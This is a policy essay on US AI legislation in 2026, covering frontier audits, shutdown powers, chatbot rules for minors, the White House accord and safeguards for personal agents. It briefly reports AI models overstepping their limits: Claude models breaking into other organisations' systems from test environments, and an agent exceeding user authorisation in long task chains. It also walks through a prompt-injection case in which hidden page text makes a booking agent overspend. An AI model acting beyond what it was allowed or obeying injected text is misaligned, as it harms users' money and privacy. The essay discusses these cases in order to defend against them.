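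The audits would not start soon. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. If officials took the full 180 days and issued that licence the next day, the duty to hire would begin about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could come six months later. If no organisation qualified, the duty would not begin.

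The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which would give the IVO a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill creates a strong incentive against this, because an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection from lawsuits is probably necessary, since few firms would otherwise agree to assess a risk that could bankrupt them. However, the quality of the audits would then depend heavily on the official who grants and revokes licences.

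An IVO would also apply an unusual standard, asking whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on simple arithmetic the model would pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. Many people would refuse to accept that chance at any plausible profit, especially if they bore the risk and someone else got most of the benefit. The bill does not require an IVO to calculate this way, but it also sets no maximum probability of disaster. Aguirre's test, which requires "high assurance" of control, is much harder to pass.

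### What follows a bad report

The IVO would send its report, with any corrections it thought necessary, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about those corrections. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion. It would also have to publish the main findings and a redacted copy of the report.

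A developer that missed these deadlines, blocked the IVO's access or misrepresented its response could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. But this part of the bill sets no fine for a developer that honestly says it disagrees with the recommendations and does not follow them. The Under Secretary's rules would have to address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, but the bill does not define those circumstances.

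The consequences depend on what the auditor finds. If the company broke its own framework, federal or state attorneys general could go to court. If it followed an inadequate framework, the main pressure would come from publicity and from officials who had the report. If the auditor found an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The hard case is a model with seriously inadequate safeguards but no sign of immediate disaster, because the bill would give officials a good description of the problem but no clear power to stop the model.

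### Emergency orders and the kill switch

In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The sponsors' summary of the draft does not list this power, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes it among the main parts of the revised bill.

The first order would be provisional and last no more than 45 days. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

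The daily fine is high enough to matter. A company with $5 billion in revenue over 36 months, the minimum for the top tier, takes in about $4.6 million a day.

This section would limit the government as well as the companies. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the administration could not have informally restricted Anthropic's models for that reason. It would have had to issue an order, notify Congress within three days and eventually defend a final order in court.

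On the day Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. They would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

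Requiring companies to build a way to shut down their models would fill a practical gap in the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary order a shutdown but would not separately require the means to carry one out. Shutting down a model can be difficult because a large developer may run copies in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and its own researchers may have agents working for days at a time. A shutdown switch also would not reach copies of weights that had been stolen or published.

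Congress would need to coordinate the two bills if it passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make a Homeland Security order on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable unless the other law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Without that reference, a company could ignore the order during an emergency.

A shutdown order would also affect products that people use every day. If officials had ordered OpenAI to suspend Astra in early October, Dots subscribers' agents would have stopped because they ran on that model, perhaps halfway through booking a trip or requesting a refund. A business that had built a customer-service agent on Astra would have lost it despite having done nothing wrong. OpenAI has since begun sending Dots tasks to several models, so it might be able to keep Dots running on another. But a FRONTIER order would normally cover modified versions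 of the suspended model, which could rule out the obvious replacement.

Officials would not always need to go that far, because the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict only certain uses, users or channels of access. If the danger came from letting a model act unattended on the internet, an order might stop agents but leave the chatbot running. Lieu and Moran's option of slowing a model down could be useful for similar reasons. The FRONTIER Act would also require each order to include a timetable for compliance, which could give a company time to finish or hand back its customers' unfinished work. But it does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm to those customers, and officials would probably make better decisions in a hurry if they had considered that harm in advance.

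### Who should set the standard

On September 16 a coalition of 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders about the legislation the Senate was preparing. The signatories of the letter, published by ARI (2026), included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose leader had called for a more measured approach than the Sanders–Casar ban. The coalition asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding and enforceable safety standards. It also wanted mandatory independent audits, closer examination of models before both internal use and public release, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

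The FRONTIER Act meets some of these demands. It would make audits mandatory and have the government set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. But each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, and the IVO's six-monthly reports would not have to come before a release. The coalition also opposes the bill's provision preventing states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers.

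Defenders of company-written frameworks usually argue that developers understand their models better than officials do, and that a standard written in Washington would soon be out of date. Developers do understand their models better today, partly because the government has so little access to them. The risk of outdated standards is a good reason to let officials revise them quickly. It is a less convincing reason to let a company decide how much danger is too much, because that is a judgement about other people's safety, which technical knowledge does not settle.

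Government testing is the main alternative to private auditors. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out in a critique of a separate plan, OpenAI's blueprint for federal oversight, that there are only about five frontier labs. The institute argues that, at that scale, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a testing deadline means little if the agency lacks the staff to meet it. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, while the FRONTIER Act authorises no comparable sum for the Under Secretary. Whether Congress wanted government testing or competent official supervision of private auditors, it would have to fund the work.

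Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models, using the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. In March she had said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI & Tech Brief* (2026) reported. She followed with a framework for frontier AI in October. Its prospects should improve in January, when she is in line to chair the committee.

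In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Their plan includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy says companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems "go into wide use". That suggests a check before release, which would put the plan closer than the FRONTIER Act to the coalition's position. The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text, so the bill will almost certainly have to wait for the new Congress.

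### Cost and delay

Other critics worry that heavy requirements would slow innovation and weaken American companies against foreign competitors. The direct cost of the FRONTIER Act's audits seems unlikely to have either effect. A company in the top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Even if its audits cost $30 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its annual spending on AI development. A company near the bottom of the large tier might have only $17 million in annual revenue, and could not pay the same bill out of sales. But it would owe only the simpler compliance audit, and to be in that tier it would have to be spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI.

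State law also already requires some of this work. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's frameworks, model reports and incident reports closely followed laws in California and New York and a bill then awaiting signature in Illinois. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan gave as one reason for their draft that companies would otherwise face dozens of different legal regimes. Londono (2026) makes a similar case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell's framework from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono thinks a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules.

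Some safety advocates object to displacing state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law. The FRONTIER Act displaces less. A deal is difficult even among people who agree on audits and reports, because displacing state law makes federal supervision attractive to industry but can make a bill worse than no bill in the eyes of people who want stronger rules.

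Delay concerns companies more than the price of an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to delay an ordinary release. A developer would not need approval and could publish its report on the day it released the model. An emergency order could cause a longer delay. A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. That is a long delay for a company like OpenAI, which released Astra, Dots and GPT-6.1 Terra within 53 days.

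## The case for regulating products in use

Neither the Sanders–Casar ban nor the FRONTIER Act would do much about an agent that wastes its user's savings or a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. Many people therefore want the law to focus on what AI products do. They hold at least three positions, which can sound alike but lead to very different laws.

Some people want rules on how AI is used instead of rules on its development, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Others want both, because people are being harmed now. The Trump administration and its allies mostly think existing law and voluntary promises by companies are enough.

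### Rules on use instead of development

In 2024, while opposing a California bill on frontier models, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate only the uses of AI. He compared AI to an electric motor, a technology that people can build into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can make a motor that is safe in every machine, he argued, so lawmakers should regulate the machines. IBM had made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, asking for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has urged Congress to punish harmful uses and leave model development largely unregulated.

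All three have money at stake. Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups and sits on the board of Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic. IBM sells AI to businesses. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and it helped fund a political committee that opposes strict AI laws. These interests are a reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion without an obvious stake of that kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades. They have also argued that safety is mostly not a property of a model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the fraud lies in the link and the choice of victim. Defences therefore belong where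 the attack arrives, such as in email filters. But they also favour transparency and reporting of AI failures, so they would accept some duties on developers that a strict "use only" position would reject.

The argument has four premises: harm depends on context, regulators with the right knowledge already exist, the best evidence comes from products in use, and rules on research place burdens on people who harm nobody.

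Personal agents are good evidence for the first premise. An attacker who hijacks a Muse agent with permission only to read email can do much less than one who hijacks an agent that can also send messages. Both agents use the same model, so a law based only on the model would not account for this difference.

The premise is much weaker for skills that are dangerous in almost any criminal's hands. If a model can break into well-defended systems unaided, who has access to it matters most. A rule on use binds companies that obey the law, but one more prohibition is unlikely to deter a thief who is already committing computer crimes. The developer can restrict access, at least if it has kept the weights private.

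Personal agents also raise a problem for Ng's motor analogy. A blender and a dialysis machine each have a particular use, but people buy Dots or Muse without deciding in advance what it is for. The same user might have it compare insurance policies in the morning and reply to a landlord in the afternoon. Congress could still regulate types of action, such as spending money or sending messages, but that is quite different from writing one set of rules for each application.

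### Whether the right regulators exist

Sector regulators often know things that an AI agency would have to learn. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill on Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that Medicare pays for. The bill would stop insurers from denying advance approval for treatment on the basis of an AI's output unless a qualified physician had reviewed the decision. Medicare officials already deal with wrongful denials, and the rule would work the same way whichever model the insurer used. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's new No Robo Bosses Act similarly bars employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers.

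Relying on sector regulators works less well when a product has no sector. When companies began selling AI companions, no federal agency was responsible for products that offer friendship. A personal agent has the opposite problem, because its tasks can fall under several regulators. If it misreads an email, books the wrong flight and overdraws a bank account to pay for it, the transport and banking regulators would each see part of the failure, and neither would be responsible for the agent as a whole.

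The usual fallback is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy. It does not need a new statute to act on a new product. But "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad terms, and a company may not learn how the FTC applies them to agents until the FTC investigates it. Sector rules therefore work well for insurers and employers but cover general-purpose agents much less completely.

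### Evidence and burdens

The third premise is partly right. Nobody could have predicted from a compute threshold that a lonely teenager would form an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot. People had to use the product before anyone could see the problem. The same is probably true of many faults in personal agents, since companies can't simulate every inbox and every shop.

However, much of the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from testing, including the hacking incidents that Sanders and Casar cite. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic alone has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments. A regulator who looked only at products in use would have had no reason to ask about such incidents.

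Evidence from use also has to reach regulators. If an agent sends $200 to the wrong shop, the customer may complain to the company and get a refund, and officials will hear nothing. A product law needs to require companies to report such errors, or regulators will have to learn about them from lawsuits and newspapers.

The last premise is that rules on research burden people who cause no harm. This is a serious objection to a broad rule such as the Sanders–Casar ban on precursors, which could apply to a researcher studying how models deceive people. It is a much weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's main duties apply only to companies with very large AI budgets and so would affect very few harmless researchers.

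Rules on use burden innocent people too. Suppose Congress required every business that puts an agent in front of customers to test it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI could afford the tests, but so would a dental practice with an agent that books appointments have to, and the dentist knows almost nothing about the model underneath. A rule for deployers can therefore land on the people least able to find or correct a fault. Congress could avoid this by putting the duty on whoever sells the finished agent, which for Dots and Muse is also the developer. (Whether anyone can fix such faults without changing the training is a further problem for people who want to leave development alone.)

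Together, the premises make a good case for regulating uses, especially where the deployer is identifiable, the harm is limited and a competent regulator already exists. They don't establish that Congress should leave development unregulated. That would require showing that the dangers arising before release, or from people who ignore the rules on use, are small or that existing law can handle them. The hacking incidents make this harder to believe than it was when Ng wrote.

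### Rules on products as well as development

People who want both kinds of rule can make their case without winning that argument, because they need to show only that AI causes different kinds of harm and that one law is unlikely to deal with all of them.

Several of the main sponsors of development bills also support product rules, judging by what they have introduced. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test frontier models, and they also sponsor the GUARD Act on chatbots for minors. Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, has a separate bill that would prohibit companies from using surveillance data to set customised prices. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the September letter asking for binding standards on frontier developers, so at least these two consumer groups do not treat product rules as a substitute for development rules. Some of the industry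 is also open to combining the two. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hopes it will pay more attention to consumer protection, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

California has moved in the same direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that Ng opposed, partly because it applied whether or not a company was using its model in a high-risk setting. He signed a narrower law on frontier developers a year later. In September 2026 he signed laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and then child-safety laws, including rules for chatbots.

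The practical objection is that Congress has limited time, and a popular bill on chatbots and children could let members say they had acted on AI and then drop the harder question of frontier models. That might happen, but Congress has hardly shown that it would otherwise spend the time on frontier models. The only enacted law in Steptoe's selective list is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which regulates a use. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice, whichever model made them. Its narrow focus on an easily understood injury probably helped it pass.

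### Chatbots for minors as a precedent

Rules on minors' use of chatbots are the closest thing to a test of product regulation for conversational AI. Concern grew after parents sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

The GUARD Act (S. 3062 in the Senate, H.R. 8623 in the House) would require chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. The version that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would also ban companies from providing minors with "AI companions", chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional relationships or therapy. Companies would have to check the ages of all chatbot users, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human at the start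 of a conversation and every 30 minutes after that. It would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly ignoring the risk that it would draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage them to kill themselves.

None of these duties depends on training compute, so a companion app running on a small open-weight model would have to comply, even though no frontier law would cover it. This is an advantage because a model does not need to be very capable to harm a vulnerable child.

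The burden falls largely on adults. To find out which users are under 18, a company has to check everyone, so people may have to hand over identity documents or let software estimate their age from their faces. The bill's broad definition of a chatbot would probably cover Muse and Dots, since both accept open-ended requests in ordinary language. Meta might then have to verify the ages of millions of Muse users. Age checks are a large intrusion for someone who only wants help with a grocery order, though some people will think them justified to keep children away from AI companions.

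It is also hard to say which products are companions. A lonely 15-year-old may treat a general assistant designed for homework and shopping as a friend. A test based on the company's design would give that child less protection, while a test based on how people use the product could cover almost any chatbot that converses well. Product rules in general have this problem, because people use products for purposes the designers didn't intend.

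On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's tracker still listed both versions of the GUARD Act as only introduced. The House passed a broader package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on June 29, but its chatbot provisions are much weaker than a ban on companions. Taken from an earlier bill, they would require providers to tell minors clearly that they are talking to an AI system and not to a person or a licensed professional. In July, *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) reviewed a new batch of AI bills that included mandatory chatbot safeguards for minors, and judged that almost none were likely to pass.

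California got further, enacting SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, when Governor Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, the law requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain protocols for users in crisis, provide parental controls, and undergo outside audits of child safety. The GUARD Act would keep minors away from companion chatbots altogether, while SB 1119 puts conditions on the products and gives parents some control. California's approach allows children to use chatbots that help them, but it depends more on the safeguards working. The audits are especially important because a crisis protocol can't help if the chatbot fails to recognise the crisis.

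SB 1119 could be a useful model for regulating personal agents, because it combines features customers can see with checks by someone outside the company. But child safety is unusually easy to legislate, because nearly everyone agrees on whom to protect and from what. An agent's user is normally an adult who has chosen to delegate a task, and people will disagree about how much risk that adult should be free to take.

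### The White House accord

The administration's alternative to both kinds of law is self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some accounts call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

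The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
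3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump said that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

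The accord is part of the case against new regulation, but it isn't an example of regulating use instead of development, because its first layer applies during training. It also does little for customers of personal agents, since none of its four layers covers purchases, privacy or children. Instinct, which sells an agent with access to people's bank cards, has not signed it.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends it more cautiously for the Cato Institute, calling it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. The best thing about the accord is probably its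 speed, because the six companies could hire outside auditors at once, whereas the FRONTIER Act's licensed audits would have to wait for officials to write rules and issue licences.

Some evidence also suggests that companies will restrain themselves. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, and three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The accord leaves company management to decide whether safety concerns should delay a release. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in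 *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Wheeler's employer, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from Google and Meta, so its financial interest would, if anything, discourage such criticism.

### What makes the accord binding

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Elon Musk joked that the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord has no legal force of its own, creates no regulatory requirements and, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), contains no stated mechanism for holding a company liable for a breach.

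Other laws might give it some force. If a company told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls but never hired one, the FTC could plausibly treat the statement as deceptive. Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* made a related point about an earlier set of pledges: the records companies create while keeping their promises could become evidence for the FTC. This works best for promises that are easy to check. It would be much harder to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust" than to prove that it had no auditor. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case, and the president, who appoints its leaders, prefers self-policing.

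Companies may also comply because they fear what the government could do to them. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the administration used export controls to impose its June restrictions on Anthropic. In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for vetting models before release, which the White House had no plans to publish, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that such a programme is voluntary "in name only" while the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. If that is right, companies face real pressure, but it depends on official discretion, and distrust of such discretion is why some people oppose regulation.

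Past voluntary pledges give some reason for doubt. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would do security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and eight more companies followed in September. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* called the commitments welcome but vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law, and several of the same companies have again promised outside checks.

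Voluntary cooperation can also expose companies to antitrust suits. In September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Companies that meet regularly to agree on safety standards may fear similar suits, especially if a standard delays a product. A statute imposing the standard would largely remove this worry, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

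The accord allows for this, stating that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws". The FRONTIER Act would make something like the third layer a legal duty. Congress would have to write rules for agents that shop and send email almost from scratch, because the accord contains no promises about them.

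## What operating rules for a personal agent would require

Suppose a traveller gives her personal agent access to her email, calendar and debit card, and asks it to book a flight for under $800. While comparing fares, the agent opens a web page where someone has written, in hidden text addressed to any AI reading the page, that the customer now wants a particular fare and needs it at once. The agent buys the non-refundable ticket for $1,400, and the traveller finds out when her bank sends an alert.

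This is a prompt injection. It can work because the traveller's request, the company's standing instructions and the contents of the web page all reach the model as text. Developers train the model to follow some of that text and treat the rest as information, but it doesn't always do so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from outside content, and that sellers who know this may write their pages to influence agents.

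Congress could impose several duties on the company selling the agent. Some would have stopped the purchase, while others would only have helped the traveller find out what happened. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents what companies already do for 30 prominent agents, as they stood on December 31, 2025. It predates Muse and Dots. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved. A blank entry therefore means that they found no published information about a safeguard, though the company may still have one.

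### Limits on access and spending

In the example, the $800 limit existed only in the text of the request, so other text the model read could override it. A law could require software outside the model to enforce the limit. The company could pay with a card number that works once and only up to $800, so a $1,400 charge would fail whatever the model had read. Muse already pays with single-use numbers, but the company selling the agent would have to build the cap with its payment provider. The traveller would only have to state the amount, as she already had.

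This duty is probably the most likely to have prevented the error, and it should be fairly easy to meet, though it makes the agent a little less useful. If a $790 fare comes to $830 with a suitcase, the agent would have to stop and ask, and the seats could sell out before the user answers. Setting the cap 10% above the stated amount would fix many such cases and still limit the overspend to $80 instead of $600. But no cap would stop a web page from steering the agent to a bad flight at $790.

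Limits on access apply the same idea to data. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary federal recommendations, advises companies that train and test agents to give the agents only the access a task needs and, where possible, to limit them to a strict list of approved network addresses. To book a flight, an agent needs to know which days the traveller is free, but it doesn't need ten years of email. Withholding the email would have stopped a worse attack, in which the hidden text told the agent to forward the traveller's bank statements to a stranger, though it would not have stopped the purchase.

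A list of approved web addresses is harder to recommend for consumers. The list might have kept the agent off the malicious page, but it could also have blocked the website of a small airline with the cheapest fare. People buy these agents largely because the agents can go anywhere on the web.

Eight of the 30 agents in the Index limit what their tools may do, according to public documents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents.

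### Confirmation before the agent pays

A second possible duty is to make the agent stop and ask for approval before doing something hard to undo. The agent's seller would have to take the details on the approval screen from the checkout page, not from the model's summary. Otherwise a misled model might ask the traveller to approve a $740 fare when the checkout page says $1,400 and "non-refundable", and she would say yes. If the approval screen showed the actual price and terms, she would refuse, provided she read it.

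People get worse at reading these screens the more of them they see, as Meta's executives acknowledged when they launched Muse. If an agent asked for approval 20 times a day and one request in a thousand was wrong, the user would see a wrong one about once every 50 days, and few people would still be checking carefully by then. A law that required approval for everything could easily protect people less than one that required it only for large, unusual or irreversible acts. Ordinary software can recognise a payment above the user's stated limit, but an email that would embarrass the user is much harder to detect.

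Confirmation also takes time, and the traveller may be asleep when the fare expires. Companies have differed on whether to require it. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, carried out tasks by itself, and the user could not easily step in before it finished. The same booking request would have been considerably riskier in Comet.

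If companies could reliably block injections, their agents would need fewer confirmations. OpenAI's test of Dots is encouraging, since none of its 16,600 attack emails succeeded. But even if each email were an independent trial, that result would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 1 in 5,500. At that rate, one such attack on each of a million users would hijack about 180 agents. The emails were not really independent, because OpenAI packed them into 100 runs, and they provide little evidence about attacks placed on web pages. Real attackers can also buy a subscription and rewrite an attack until it works.

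Other products have done worse. In 2025, security researchers found several injection vulnerabilities in Comet. Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, and an attacker could use a web address to extract data from services the user had connected. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index had documented defences against injection.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. When OpenAI tested Dots on chains of tasks with shifting limits, the agent went moderately beyond what the user had authorised in nearly a fifth of the longest chains. Good injection defences should therefore not exempt a company from the spending cap, which limits the loss from bad purchases the defences don't prevent.

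### Verifiable identity

A website usually can't tell whether a visitor is a person or an agent. A law could require agents to identify themselves in a way that is hard to fake. The company behind an agent can do this by using a secret key to attach a digital signature to each request the agent sends. The website then checks the signature against a key the company has published. In the Index, ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its requests. For seven of the 30 products, companies published stable technical details that let websites recognise the agent, while six products imitated the traffic of an ordinary Chrome browser.

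A signature would only have shown the airline that a genuine agent from a known company was trying to buy a $1,400 ticket, so the airline would still have sold it. The agent would also need to carry proof of what its user had allowed, such as "flights only, up to $800, until Friday", so that the airline's system could refuse the sale. The agent's seller would have to issue that proof, and every shop would have to check it.

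If the proof shows an $800 limit, an airline can tell how much the customer is willing to pay and may show her fares just below that amount. A better design would let the seller check only whether a particular purchase is within the limit. A permanent identifier for each user would also make it easier for sellers to link that person's purchases, so the signature should probably identify the company behind the agent rather than the user.

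Websites also gain power over agents that identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, and used this to justify ignoring the files in which websites tell automated visitors to stay away. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Alexa, and Perplexity benefits if shops can't block it. If the law required agents to identify themselves but didn't limit when shops may refuse them, large platforms could block competitors much more easily.

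### Activity logs

A log would have been the traveller's best way to find out what went wrong. To be useful, it would have to record her request, the pages the agent read, each action it took, any approval she gave, and the model version. The page with the hidden text would then appear just before the purchase. The seller would keep the log, and the traveller would need a right to see it in a form she could understand.

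A log would not have prevented anything. Logs mainly help people afterward, such as a customer disputing a charge or an engineer who finds the same malicious page in a hundred other bookings.

Keeping logs reduces users' privacy, because a log detailed enough to trace a mistake must contain much of what the agent saw, including private emails, and storing it all in one place makes it a target for thieves. A sensible compromise would be to keep full logs for a few months and only a record of payments after that. Letting users delete their logs protects their privacy further, but also destroys evidence they might need if the agent makes a mistake.

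Sellers differ widely here too. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six gave a summary. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit. A model's stated reasoning is also a poor substitute for a record of its actions, since the reasoning might describe an $800 flight while the payment record shows $1,400.

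### Testing before release, and again after updates

Before selling the agent, the company could have it book flights on thousands of simulated websites, some containing injections, and count how often it overspent. Such tests make the traveller's loss less likely but can't rule it out. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 simulated bookings without a failure. If each cost a dollar to run, the total would be $30,000, which is trivial for OpenAI and affordable for most funded startups. Building realistic websites and attacks would probably cost more than running the tests.

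The tests need to cover the finished agent. Leon Staufer points out in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that safety-critical behaviour depends on an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the underlying model.

Companies publish little about the safety of their agents. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document written specifically for them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 240 safety-related entries in the Index, 135 were blank. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but unpublished tests don't help a customer choose between two agents. Customers could compare agents much more easily if the law required sellers to publish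 results from a common test.

A good test result before release can go out of date quickly. OpenAI began routing Dots tasks to different models about two months after launch, and a new model may be vulnerable to an injection that the old one resisted. New tools and permissions can also change the result, so a duty to retest would have to cover changes to the agent as well as new models. If an update had introduced the weakness that affected the traveller, rerunning the old tests might well have revealed it.

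Companies could automate most of the retesting, so the cost would be modest. Waiting for a full set of tests before installing an urgent security fix could leave customers exposed, so the law could let companies install such fixes first and finish testing within a few days.

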